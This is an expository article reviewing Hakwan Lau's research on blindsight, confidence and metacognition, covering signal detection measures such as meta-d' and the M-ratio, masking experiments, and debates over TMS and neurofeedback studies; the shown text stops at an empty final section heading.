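# Hakwan Lau's research on metacognition, blindsight and subjective awareness

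## Blindsight, confidence and how metacognition is measured

Hakwan Lau is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies visual awareness, particularly how people's reports of seeing, and their confidence, differ from how accurately they respond. He received his doctorate from Oxford in 2005 and has worked at University College London, Columbia University and the University of California, Los Angeles, according to The Transmitter's profile, *Hakwan Lau*. He became a team leader at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan in 2021, and in September 2024 he joined the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, where he co-directs a brain-imaging centre. These dates come from the institute's biography, *Hakwan Lau*.

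Much of Lau's work starts from blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, leaves a person apparently blind in the part of the visual field opposite the damage. Yet when pressed to guess, some of these patients can detect or identify a stimulus at rates well above chance while denying that they see anything. This ability is called blindsight. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) traces the modern research to Larry Weiskrantz and Nicholas Humphrey, who reported in 1967 that a monkey with damage to the visual cortex on both sides still blinked at stimuli and reached for them. It was unclear what the monkey experienced, but Weiskrantz could ask human patients. He gave them "commentary keys" to press after each forced guess, indicating whether they had consciously seen the stimulus or were responding on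 some other basis. He concluded that the good guesses were subjectively unconscious, though some researchers think that the patients see weakly and are reluctant to say so.

On every trial of this procedure, the patient answers one question about the stimulus and one about his own state. If one answer can change without the other, awareness might vary while the capacity to process a stimulus stays the same. This rarely happens in everyday vision. A brighter flash is easier to identify and also easier to report seeing, so an experiment that compares brain activity for seen and unseen flashes usually compares good performance with poor performance as well. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) therefore treats task performance as a confound and recommends comparing conditions in which it is equal. A difference in reported awareness between two such conditions is relative blindsight,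 which Lau has looked for in healthy observers. To show that performance is equal, however, a researcher needs a measure of it that is unaffected by an observer's reluctance to say "seen".

### Signal detection theory and the criterion problem

Signal detection theory supplies such a measure. Suppose an observer watches a screen and says on each trial whether a faint patch appeared. The theory assumes that each trial produces a noisy amount of internal evidence, which we can picture as a single number. On blank trials, the numbers form a bell curve around a low average. On trials with a patch, they form a similar curve around a higher average, and the two curves overlap. The observer has only the number to go on, so she must set a cut-off, called the criterion, and say "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

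Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two curves in units of their common standard deviation. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, show how to recover it from two observable proportions. The hit rate is the share of patch trials on which the observer says "seen", and the false-alarm rate is the share of blank trials on which she says it. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

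d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where c is the criterion, measured from the point midway between the two curves.

An observer with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 has a d' of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion of 0. A second observer, with a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.023, has the same d', 0 − (−2) = 2, but a criterion of 1. If patches appear on half of the trials, the first observer says "seen" on 50% of all trials and the second on about 26%. In the model, both receive the same quality of evidence, but the second needs stronger evidence before saying "seen".

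The criterion problem affects every claim that someone perceived a stimulus unconsciously. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) explain that an observer who reports not seeing a stimulus may have had no conscious perception of it, or a weak one that fell short of a conservative criterion. Ordinary caution can produce the second case. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of people who fail to report unexpected objects, gives the example of participants who answer "no" because they doubt that they could identify the object if asked. Experimenters can also shift the criterion. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) punished observers with sounds and loss of money and found that their awareness ratings changed. A published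 reply, *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, accepts that context affects such ratings but denies that this is a reason to give up subjective measures.

### Judging one's own judgments

Researchers call a decision about a stimulus a type 1 judgment, and a decision about whether that answer was right a type 2 judgment. A confidence rating is a type 2 judgment, and metacognition, in this literature, is the ability to make such judgments. The analysis begins with a table that cross-classifies trials by accuracy and confidence. The table here shows results for two imaginary observers, A and B, over 100 trials each.

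| Type 1 judgment | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Type 2 hit (A: 60, B: 52) | Type 2 miss (A: 20, B: 28) |
| Wrong | Type 2 false alarm (A: 5, B: 13) | Type 2 correct rejection (A: 15, B: 7) |

Observers A and B are both right on 80 of 100 trials and highly confident on 65. A is confident on 75% of her correct trials and 25% of her errors, whereas B is confident on 65% of each, so his confidence carries no information about whether he is right. Only A has metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's errors. Both have the same metacognitive bias, the overall tendency to give high or low confidence regardless of accuracy.

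Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, and it makes sense only when people give their confidence as a probability. Someone who says "80%" on every trial and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but no metacognitive sensitivity. Fleming and Lau describe the reverse case, a person who is right on 60% of questions and rates each correct answer 90% likely to be right and each error 80% likely. She is badly overconfident, but her ratings perfectly separate her correct answers from her errors. The Brier score, a common overall measure of probability judgments, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. It is 0.16 for the first person and about 0.26 for the second, so the first person scores better despite having no metacognitive sensitivity.

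### Why the simpler measures fall short

Understanding what is wrong with the obvious measures of metacognitive sensitivity requires a model of where confidence comes from. Maniscalco and Lau use the simplest one in their 2014 chapter. The observer bases her confidence on the same internal evidence as her decision, and reports high confidence when that evidence lies beyond further criteria set on either side of the decision criterion. If she chooses between two stimuli with a d' of 2 and no preference for either answer, and is confident whenever the evidence is more than one unit from her decision criterion, her type 2 hit rate is 0.59 and her type 2 false-alarm rate is 0.14. By construction, her confidence draws on all the evidence that her decision used.

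If the observer becomes more reserved and requires two units instead of one, the correlation between her confidence and accuracy falls from 0.33 to 0.18, even though neither the evidence nor her access to it has changed. Correlations therefore mix bias with sensitivity, and Fleming and Lau raise the same objection to gamma, a rank correlation long popular in memory research. Applying the d' formula to the type 2 rates, as z(type 2 hit rate) − z(type 2 false-alarm rate), doesn't solve the problem. This "type 2 d'" rises from 1.3 to 1.5 when the observer becomes more reserved. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, but the evidence on correct trials and on errors doesn't have that form, because the type 1 criterion cuts each curve in two.

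The area under the type 2 ROC curve, or type 2 AUROC, avoids that assumption. The researcher takes each step of the confidence scale as the dividing line between "high" and "low", plots the type 2 hit rate against the type 2 false-alarm rate at each step, and measures the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 is chance level. Because the curve covers every possible confidence criterion, a shift in bias does not change it, but the difficulty of the task does. On the model just described, an observer who uses all the available evidence has an area of about 0.80 when d' is 2 and about 0.66 when d' is 1. A researcher who compared an easy condition with a hard one would therefore find a difference in metacognition even if only the stimuli differed.

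### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure designed to remove both influences. Because d' and the criterion determine an ideal observer's type 2 curve, an actual type 2 curve implies some value of d'. The researcher first calculates the observer's d' and criterion from her decisions alone. The researcher then sets the decisions aside and finds the ideal observer, with a similar response bias, who would have been most likely to give the actual confidence ratings. The d' of that ideal observer is meta-d'.

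Meta-d' and d' are in the same units, so one can divide the first by the second to get the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. If a person's decisions show a d' of 2.0 and her confidence ratings fit an ideal observer with a d' of 1.4, her M-ratio is 0.7. On the usual interpretation, she had lost 30% of the evidence available for the decision by the time she rated her confidence. Raw meta-d' measures how informative her ratings are about her errors, without adjusting for d'. If two people both have a meta-d' of 1, their ratings are equally informative, but if one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2, their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5.

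In the 2012 paper's visual task, observers chose between two successive intervals, and their metacognitive sensitivity was close to the ideal but significantly below it. The ratio can also exceed 1. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, explains that people may draw on hunches when they rate their confidence, or keep processing the stimulus after they decide. The method needs only a record of choices and confidence ratings, and researchers have applied it to language models.

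Meta-d' does not explain why metacognitive efficiency is low. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials from an observer with a d' of 2, adding noise to the evidence behind the confidence rating but not to the evidence behind the decision. The fitted meta-d' was 1.07. Confidence criteria that vary from trial to trial would also lower meta-d', so a low value alone could reflect either cause. They call the measure "descriptive but not explanatory", which seems right and limits what anyone can infer from a low M-ratio in a patient or a machine.

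### How the measures perform on real data

For some years, researchers largely assumed the M-ratio's advantages without testing them. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, tested it on a public collection of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants and found no measure wholly independent of task performance. The M-ratio declined slightly as d' rose. It was also unstable: even among people with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had negative values and 4% had values above 1.5.

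Rahnev (2025) ran the broadest test of metacognition measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, covering 17 measures and six large datasets. He checked their validity by corrupting a small share of the confidence ratings, lowering them by one point on correct trials and raising them by one point on errors. Every measure fell, as a valid one should. In one dataset, average meta-d' dropped from 1.14 to 0.72 when he altered 6% of trials. This is a modest standard, because a measure can pass and still respond to things other than metacognitive sensitivity.

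The measures differed widely in how much they depended on task difficulty. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, meta-d' rose by an average of 2.47 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and type 2 AUROC by 2.29. The M-ratio fell by only 0.18, which suggests that dividing meta-d' by d' corrects slightly too much. The main alternative, subtracting d' from meta-d', depended more on difficulty, with a fall of 0.58.

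The main weakness of these measures is their reliability. When Rahnev split each person's trials into odd and even halves, the two estimates agreed well for all 17 measures, provided there were at least 100 trials. Estimates from different days agreed poorly for most measures. For the M-ratio, the test-retest correlation was 0.16 with 50 trials and only 0.42 with 400. These figures come from a single dataset of 70 people tested over six days, but they give reason to doubt studies that treat the M-ratio as a fixed trait and correlate it with, for example, brain anatomy. They matter less for experiments that compare conditions within the same observers, where a measure has to be precise but need not rank people consistently.

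### Which measure tracks awareness

Fleming and Lau argue against treating metacognitive sensitivity as a measure of awareness, even though a blindsight patient who cannot tell his good guesses from his bad ones seems to lack an experience to consult. Metacognitive sensitivity compares confidence with the outside world, not with what the person experiences. Someone who vividly hallucinates a target will be confidently wrong and score badly despite having the experience. Conversely, some blindsight patients have a hunch that a stimulus is present without any visual experience of it, and the hunch can raise their metacognitive sensitivity above chance.

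Fleming and Lau prefer to infer awareness from metacognitive bias, meaning the level of confidence or visibility that people report when d' is equal, and to use metacognitive sensitivity to check that the ratings are not random. However, two different criteria would also produce a difference in reported visibility at equal d', as with the two observers whose d' was 2. They accept that such a difference counts as evidence about awareness only if the reported confidence comes solely from introspection on the experience in question.

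## Behavioural experiments with healthy observers

Healthy observers have no brain damage to separate accuracy from awareness, so Lau looked for a stimulus that would. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) used metacontrast masking, in which a second figure, the mask, appears just after the target and fits closely around its outline. On each trial, the target was a white square or diamond shown briefly on a black screen. Participants chose between "square" and "diamond", then indicated whether they had seen the target or only guessed.

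The effect of the mask depends on the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the time from the onset of the target to the onset of the mask. People identify the target easily when the SOA is very short or very long, and do worse in between. A plot of accuracy against SOA is therefore U-shaped, and two SOAs on opposite sides of the dip can give the same accuracy. In Lau and Passingham's data, participants identified the shape about equally well at 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds they more often said that they had guessed. Lau and Passingham called this relative blindsight.

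They then used functional MRI to compare brain activity at the two SOAs. The mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (area 46), towards the front and side of the brain, was more active at 100 milliseconds, where participants reported seeing more. The extracts in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), a blog post on the experiment, add that no other region differed, and that the parietal cortex showed no significant difference even at liberal statistical thresholds. When Lau and Passingham compared correct with incorrect trials, they found widespread differences in frontal, parietal and temporal areas, much like the network that earlier studies had linked to visual consciousness. Most of those studies had not matched performance, so some of the parietal activity they found may have reflected differences in performance.

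The two conditions in the imaging experiment differed physically as well as in reported awareness, although Lau and Passingham say that a further analysis ruled out stimulus timing as the cause of the result. The experiment found no difference in parietal activity, but this is weak evidence that the parietal cortex plays no part in awareness.

Early visual processing can evidently also differ when accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity are the same. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to detect an illusory triangle in a rapid stream of images. They made the task harder either with a mask or by placing the triangle soon after another target, when attention is still occupied. They adjusted the mask until accuracy was the same in both conditions, and participants also showed the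 same metacognitive sensitivity, or insight into their errors. Yet a classifier trained on the participants' brain waves detected the triangle less well under masking between 200 and 250 milliseconds after it appeared. Between 375 and 475 milliseconds, the two conditions no longer differed.

### Different cues and different criteria

In *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) raised this kind of objection to the 2006 experiment, disputing what the observers had been looking at. They first repeated the experiment with 30 students and the same shapes, and got the same result. Accuracy was about equal at SOAs of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but "seen" reports were significantly less frequent at 35.

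At the short SOA, observers see target and mask as one white figure, because the visual system tends to fuse two brief images that arrive in quick succession. The target does not quite fill the opening in the mask, so four small black triangles of background remain visible. Their arrangement differs between the square and the diamond, so an observer can work out the shape without seeing it as a shape. At the long SOA, target and mask look separate and the observer sees the square or diamond directly. Jannati and Di Lollo call the feature an observer uses to decide the "criterion content", a term from Daniel Kahneman's work on masking. They suggest that the triangles were informative enough to support the same accuracy but less conspicuous than a whole shape, so observers were less willing to say "seen". They admit that this last step is speculative.

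In their second experiment, the target was two columns of three dots with one dot missing, and 22 new observers said whether the gap was on the left or the right. The mask was more columns of dots on either side. Fusing target and mask no longer gave the extra cue, so observers had to rely on the missing dot at every SOA. Accuracy matched between SOAs of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and between SOAs of 56 and 112 milliseconds. "Seen" reports were also about equal within each pair.

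This is good evidence that the 2006 effect depends on the particular figures, but it does not show that the triangles caused it. Jannati and Di Lollo changed the whole stimulus, not only the cue, and a null result from 22 people may not rule out a modest effect. In their data, the gap between accuracy and "seen" reports still varied with SOA, and reports lagged behind accuracy when the SOA was short. They attribute this to the crowded look of the display. They accept that relative blindsight may be possible in principle, but doubt that metacontrast is a suitable way to find it.

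In a third experiment, with 11 observers, they kept the dots but changed one phrase of the instructions. Observers now had to press the "seen" button if they *thought* they saw the target, rather than if they *actually* saw it. "Seen" reports rose markedly, but accuracy did not change. The rise was largest at intermediate SOAs, so a shift in criterion can change the pattern of reports across SOAs as well as their overall level.

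Balsdon and Azzopardi (2015), in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, argued that criteria could account for the whole effect. They too reproduced the 2006 result, but it disappeared when they measured accuracy with a forced-choice task in which a preference for one answer cannot affect the score, and also when they varied the criterion for awareness. When they derived bias-free measures of both performance and awareness from confidence ratings, they found neither relative nor absolute blindsight.

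Their change to the accuracy measure matters because percentage correct depends on response bias as well as sensitivity. An observer with a d' of 2 who strongly prefers the answer "square", with a criterion one unit away from neutral, will be right on about 74% of trials. An unbiased observer with a d' of only 1.3 will be right just as often. Two SOAs with equal accuracy may therefore differ in sensitivity, which could explain a difference in "seen" reports between them.

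Lau has a theoretical reason not to dismiss every difference in criterion as a nuisance. He defends a higher-order theory of consciousness, on which awareness of a stimulus depends on how later stages of the brain represent the early sensory signal. Jannati and Di Lollo quote his argument that a change in the later representation alone could change the experience. If so, the process that decides whether a signal counts as "seen" might be part of awareness. But it is hard to believe that one altered phrase in the instructions changed what the dots looked like. At least some shifts in criterion affect only the report, and the 2006 data cannot show whether the shift in that experiment also affected awareness.

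### Modelling how reports and accuracy separate

Maniscalco and Lau returned to the effect in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness* (2016), collecting visibility ratings along with decisions about the shape. They again found SOAs at which accuracy was similar but visibility differed. At similar accuracy, the ratings could also differ in how well they predicted whether the answer was right. Maniscalco and Lau then compared three families of models to explain where the ratings come from.

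In a single-channel model, the decision and the rating use the same evidence. Moving the criterion for "visible" changes how often an observer gives a high rating, but in the simplest version meta-d', the measure of how informative the ratings are, remains tied to d'. The model therefore has difficulty explaining ratings that become less informative while d' stays the same. A dual-channel model has two independent streams that contribute differently to the decision and the rating. The ratings can then vary separately from the decision, but there is less reason to expect them to track accuracy. In a hierarchical model, the decision uses an early stage of processing, and a later stage produces the rating by evaluating the quality of that early signal. Ratings track accuracy because they depend on the early signal, but the later stage can lose information or use different criteria. Maniscalco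 and Lau found that the hierarchical models gave the best balance between closeness of fit and complexity.

How widely such a result applies depends on the observers tested, because an observer has a matched pair of SOAs only if her accuracy dips and then recovers as SOA increases, and many people's does not. *Individual differences in subjective experience and objective performance in metacontrast masking* (2012) describes one group whose accuracy rose with SOA and another whose accuracy fell, with identical stimuli. Some observers were close to perfect throughout and others were barely above chance. Models fitted to observers who show the dissociation can explain how it arises in them but cannot establish how common it is.

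The 2016 results weaken the claim that a single shift in criterion explains everything, since such a shift would not by itself make ratings less informative. They do much less to answer Jannati and Di Lollo's objection. The targets and masks were of the same kind as in 2006, so the small triangles were presumably still there at short SOAs. If observers inferred the shape from the triangles at one SOA and saw it directly at another, their ratings might well differ in both level and informativeness. A hierarchical model could fit that pattern closely without identifying its cause. Answering that objection would require two matched conditions in which observers demonstrably use the same cue.

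In *Attention induces conservative subjective biases in visual perception* (2011), Rahnev and colleagues, including Lau, found that people were more liberal in reporting a stimulus when they paid less attention to it, even at matched sensitivity. They propose that inattention makes the internal signal more variable while the criterion for reporting it stays the same. In a hypothetical example, an observer says "seen" when the evidence exceeds 1.5 units. With attention, the evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 1 on target trials, with a standard deviation of 1. Without attention, the blank average is still 0, but the target average and the standard deviation are both 1.5. Sensitivity (d') is 1 in both cases, but the observer says "seen" on 31% of attended targets and 50% of unattended ones, and false alarms rise from 7% to 16%. The result may help explain why people feel that they see a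 whole scene while attending to little of it, though the model leaves open whether the unattended stimulus looks more vivid.

### Betting on one's own perception

Absolute blindsight is the stronger claim that a person can discriminate a stimulus above chance with no awareness of it. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, tested it with a method that does not ask observers to decide what counts as "seen". In their two-interval forced-choice (2IFC) task, each trial had two short intervals of flickering masks, only one of which also contained a faint striped patch tilted to the left or right. Observers judged the tilt in both intervals, so one of their two answers was always a guess. They also bet on the answer they felt more confident in, and earned points if it was correct.

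An observer with absolute blindsight would get the tilt right more than half the time, but each judgment would feel to her like a guess about a blank, so she would bet on the target interval only half the time. A merely cautious observer with a faint impression of the patch may refuse to call it "seen", but she can still bet on the interval that contained it. Comparing intervals therefore avoids the criterion problem that affects "seen or guessed" reports.

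Nine people took part, each completing 2,600 trials over five sessions. In the first experiment, they believed that both intervals contained a patch, and they bet before giving their tilt answers. Three of them also did a second experiment, in which they knew that one interval was blank, bet after giving their tilt answers and received feedback on their bets. The results were very similar. As soon as observers could discriminate the tilt above chance, they also bet on the target interval above chance.

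The observers' bets were less accurate than their tilt judgments. At the contrast where they got the tilt right 75% of the time, they bet on the target interval only 68.6% of the time. This looks like partial unawareness, so Peters and Lau built an ideal observer to find out how well anyone could bet. For each interval, the model calculates the probability of each tilt from the noisy evidence, averaging over the possible contrasts because it isn't given the true one. It chooses the likelier tilt and takes that tilt's probability as its confidence. It then bets on the interval with the higher confidence.

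The ideal observer's bets were less accurate than its tilt judgments by a similar amount. The bet is harder than the tilt judgment because it is affected by noise from both intervals rather than one. Occasionally, noise in the blank interval resembles a tilted patch so strongly that the model bets on that interval, even when it has judged the real patch correctly. An observer who loses no information between decision and confidence will therefore still bet on the target less often than she identifies it, so the shortfall is not evidence of unconscious perception.

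Peters and Lau also checked that people were rating their confidence and not just detecting the patch. As contrast rose, observers bet more often on the target interval when they had judged its tilt correctly, but not when they had judged it wrongly. Peters and Lau then added noise to the model's bets to imitate an observer with poorer access to her own decisions. On average, this made the fit slightly worse, with the proportion of variance explained falling from 0.565 with no added noise to 0.563 with a little and 0.539 with the most they tried. In three of the twelve data sets, a small amount of noise slightly improved the fit. The data are therefore strong evidence against a range of accuracy with no awareness at all, but weaker evidence against a slight loss of information.

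Results from nine observers and one kind of stimulus could not settle the question for all of vision. One criticism was that these masks disrupt vision too early for any unconscious processing to remain. In *Continuous flash suppression and monocular pattern masking impact subjective awareness similarly*, Knotts, Lau and Peters (2018) compared them with continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye suppress a target shown to the other. Both intervals now contained a target, each hidden by a different method, and a difference in confidence at equal accuracy would have indicated relative blindsight. They found no such difference in three experiments, the first of which had 20 people in its analysis. They expected a relative difference to be easier to detect than a complete absence of awareness, which makes the null result more informative.

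Faces seemed a promising exception, because some researchers think emotional expressions can reach the brain's emotional circuits without passing through conscious vision. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* (Rajananda, Zhu and Peters, 2020) tested 29 online participants, who saw a neutral face and a happy or fearful one, named both emotions and bet on one of their answers. Accuracy rose from chance at 5% of the expression's full intensity to 90% at 75% intensity. Whenever participants could identify the emotion, their bets showed that they had some access to the features they had used.

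These experiments concern direct discrimination, in which people try to identify the stimulus itself. Peters and Lau acknowledge that the experiments do not rule out subliminal priming, where an unreported stimulus speeds up a response to something else. However, they criticise priming studies that call a stimulus unconscious merely because people say they did not see it. In their informal survey of researchers, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64% did not think anyone had convincingly shown that the threshold for awareness is higher than the threshold for discrimination.

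### Whether confidence measures experience

The betting method rests on the assumption that a person who can tell a real perception from a guess is aware of what she perceived. But she might have a reliable hunch without any visual experience, as some blindsight patients do. Peters and Lau regard this as mainly a matter of terminology. Following an older tradition in psychophysics, they define conscious awareness to include a hunch that tracks a visual process, even if the hunch is not visual. They also ran a control study in which observers chose the interval that looked more *visible*. Performance again rose above chance as soon as observers could discriminate the tilt.

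Counting hunches as awareness is legitimate, but it means the main experiments show only that people have some access to the information they use, not that they visually experience it. The visibility control is more direct evidence about experience, though someone forced to choose between two intervals could also answer from a hunch.

More recent work shows that confidence can change when experience apparently does not. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) had people judge a line's length against a reference line and rate their confidence as high or low. On other trials, people reproduced the line's length by adjusting a new line with a mouse. They did not know in advance which task was coming. The researchers biased answers towards "long" or "short" in one of three ways.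 Some participants saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. Others saw three times as many long lines as short ones, or the reverse. The rest lost five points for one kind of error and one point for the other.

In the 204 people analysed, all three manipulations shifted both decisions and the line length at which people were least confident, but only the illusion changed the lengths that people reproduced. If reproduction shows how long a line looked, then base rates and penalties altered confidence without altering experience. This is more striking for the penalties, which gave no information about which answer was right. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues note that other influences can also bias reproduction, but think it unlikely that such a bias would have exactly cancelled a real perceptual change. The effect on confidence still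 depended on the source of the bias. The illusion affected confidence more than decisions, while base rates and penalties affected decisions more than confidence.

This concern applies more to the "seen or guessed" experiments than to the 2IFC betting task. Expectations, rewards and caution can all affect a single rating, and any of them might differ between two conditions with equal accuracy. In the betting task, the target was equally likely to come first or second, so a general preference for one interval could not have produced the result. Observers might have used their response times as a clue, since people tend to answer faster when there is something to see. But in the first experiment they bet before answering, and they did just as well.

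## Brain interventions and blindsight patients

Brain scans in the 2006 experiment showed more activity in the prefrontal cortex when people reported seeing more, but scans cannot show whether such activity contributes to awareness or follows from it. In an intervention, researchers change the activity and measure the effect on people's reports. If a region contributes to awareness or confidence but not to the decision about the stimulus, disturbing it should change the reports without changing accuracy.

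### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

In 2010, Rounis, Lau and colleagues tried this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses that induce currents in the cortex below. They used theta-burst stimulation, a rapid series of pulses that probably dampens a region for some minutes, so participants could do the task after the pulses stopped. Twenty people received 20 seconds of it over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on each side of the head and, in another session, sham stimulation. They then saw a square and a diamond side by side, followed by a mask, and reported which shape was on which side and whether the view was clear or unclear. The program adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. Real stimulation lowered meta-d' minus d' by about 0.4 compared with sham, meaning the clarity ratings became less informative about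 accuracy, although accuracy did not change.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to replicate this with 90 people in five groups. The relevant comparison is between the 17 people who received stimulation over the prefrontal cortex and the 18 controls who received it over the top of the head. Participants rated their confidence instead of clarity. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone whose hit or false-alarm rate, for either the decision or the confidence rating, was below 0.05 or above 0.95. After this and other exclusions, 12 people remained in each of these two groups, and the study found no sign of impairment. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the original effect and no effect fit the data, was 0.46. By convention, only values below about 0.33 count as substantial evidence for no effect,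 so this null result was inconclusive.

In a second experiment, they gave 27 people prefrontal stimulation and analysed data from 17. Metacognition changed by at least as much as the original effect in seven of these, but it improved in four and was impaired in three. Six of the seven also changed markedly after stimulation of the control site. Nobody showed the predicted pattern, which was impairment after prefrontal stimulation and no change after control stimulation.

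The dispute that followed was mostly about the exclusions. When Bor and colleagues added the excluded participants back into the analysis of the first experiment, the prefrontal group did significantly worse than the control group (one-tailed p = 0.037). They regarded this result as invalid because meta-d' depends on the z function, which becomes very steep near 0 and 1. Raising a hit rate from 0.50 to 0.54 adds 0.10 to z, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.68, so a few trials can change the estimate greatly when rates are near 0 or 1. In the original study, 13 of the 20 participants had at least one block with such extreme rates.

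Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) replied in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation* by simulating 1,000 experiments in which stimulation impaired metacognition and 1,000 in which it had no effect. The exclusions barely raised the false positive rate, from 4.6% to 4.8%. A significant effect disappeared after exclusions in 8.9% of the experiments with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one. If a real effect was as likely as not beforehand, this pattern would raise its probability to 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029), or about 75%. Lau advised on the work but declined to be a co-author because he disagreed with editorial decisions during the review.

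This calculation is too generous to the original finding because it considers only whether each test reached significance and leaves out the second experiment. The significant difference in the first experiment also came more from an unexpected improvement in the control group (0.45) than from a decline in the prefrontal group (0.29). Ruby and colleagues suggest that stimulating the control site may itself have changed behaviour, but in that case the difference is little evidence about the prefrontal cortex. Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Ruby et al*, add that the difference disappeared under two other ways of estimating meta-d' from the same data. They also argue that the false-positive rate should not decide whether to exclude someone, because a score that no longer measures metacognition should be excluded regardless.

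Both sides accept that the studies were too small. Ruby and colleagues estimated that the original design had a 31% chance of detecting an effect of the reported size. When they applied the exclusions to the original data, only seven people remained and the effect disappeared.

Later stimulation studies have had mixed results. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, which used individual brain scans to position the coil, concluded that the lateral prefrontal cortex plays a causal role in metacognition of faces. *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness* (2023) reports another failure to replicate, which it calls inconclusive. Ruby and colleagues cite an experiment in which theta-burst stimulation further forward in the prefrontal cortex improved metacognition. They have better support from a 2014 study by Fleming and colleagues, in which patients with prefrontal damage had about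 50% lower metacognitive efficiency, although the study included only seven such patients. A prefrontal contribution to metacognition is therefore plausible, but the 2010 result adds little evidence for it.

### Training the brain to be more confident

Disruption can make confidence less accurate simply by adding noise, so pushing confidence up or down on demand would be better evidence that it has its own basis in the brain. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), with Lau as senior author, tried to do this in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*. They first scanned 17 people who judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They used these scans to train a classifier to recognise each person's frontal and parietal activity patterns for high and low confidence.

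Ten participants went on to neurofeedback. On each trial they used any mental strategy they liked to try to enlarge a disc on the screen, and a larger disc earned them more money. They did not know that the disc's size depended on how closely their brain activity matched one of the two patterns. Everyone trained for two days on the high-confidence pattern and two days on the low-confidence pattern, in either order and at least a week apart. When asked afterwards which they had done first, five guessed correctly and four incorrectly.

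Confidence rose after nine of the ten high-confidence trainings and fell after seven of the ten low-confidence trainings, with no change in accuracy. In the first week, high-confidence training raised ratings by about 0.4 points. The evidence for lowering confidence is much weaker than the evidence for raising it. The downward effect was just over a third as large, and it reached significance only in a one-sided test (p = 0.047) after Cortese and colleagues had scaled up the second week's changes to allow for weaker training effects.

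High-confidence training also reduced meta-d', because confidence rose mainly on errors. A simple shift in the confidence criterion should have left meta-d' unchanged, so Cortese and colleagues argue that they altered confidence itself and not just how participants reported it. They concede that a sceptic could always say that only the reports had changed. The experiment also does not single out the prefrontal cortex, since seven of the ten participants were best at producing the target pattern in the parietal region.

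### Disturbing the visual cortex

TMS over the visual cortex at the back of the head briefly suppresses vision, so it imitates the damage behind blindsight more closely. Some earlier studies reported that people could still discriminate stimuli they denied seeing after such a pulse, but critics attributed the denials to a cautious criterion for reporting. Peters, Fesi and colleagues therefore adapted the two-interval betting task in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection* (2017). Fourteen people judged the tilt of a small bar in each of two intervals, then chose the interval in which the bar was more visible. In one of the intervals, a pulse arrived about a tenth of a second after the bar.

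The pulse lowered d' by an average of 1.11, but people did not allow for this when judging what they saw. When both intervals were blank, they chose the one with the pulse as more visible 61% of the time. This is the opposite of blindsight, because stimulation worsened vision but raised reported visibility.

Peters and colleagues explain the result with two model observers. Both receive noisier evidence when the pulse arrives, but only one accounts for the added noise. That observer gives the evidence less weight and should choose the stimulated blank interval 43% of the time. The other judges the evidence by the usual level of noise, so it treats extreme values as strong signals. If the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, for example, values more than two units from zero occur on 32% of blank trials instead of 5%. The fitted version of this second observer chose the stimulated blank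 interval 58% of the time, close to what people did.

The evidence was less clear on trials with a bar in both intervals. People chose the stimulated interval 52% of the time when accuracy was equal, which did not differ significantly from either model's prediction, although the uninformed observer fitted the full curve better. Stimulation can also produce flashes of light, which people might have mistaken for the bar. Peters and colleagues think this unlikely because they set the pulse's strength by how well it suppressed vision. In a control group of 13, the coil drifted out of place and mostly failed to suppress vision, and people had no preference for the stimulated interval. This rules out a bias from merely feeling the pulse, but the misplaced coil might also have caused fewer flashes.

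### A criterion left over from before the injury

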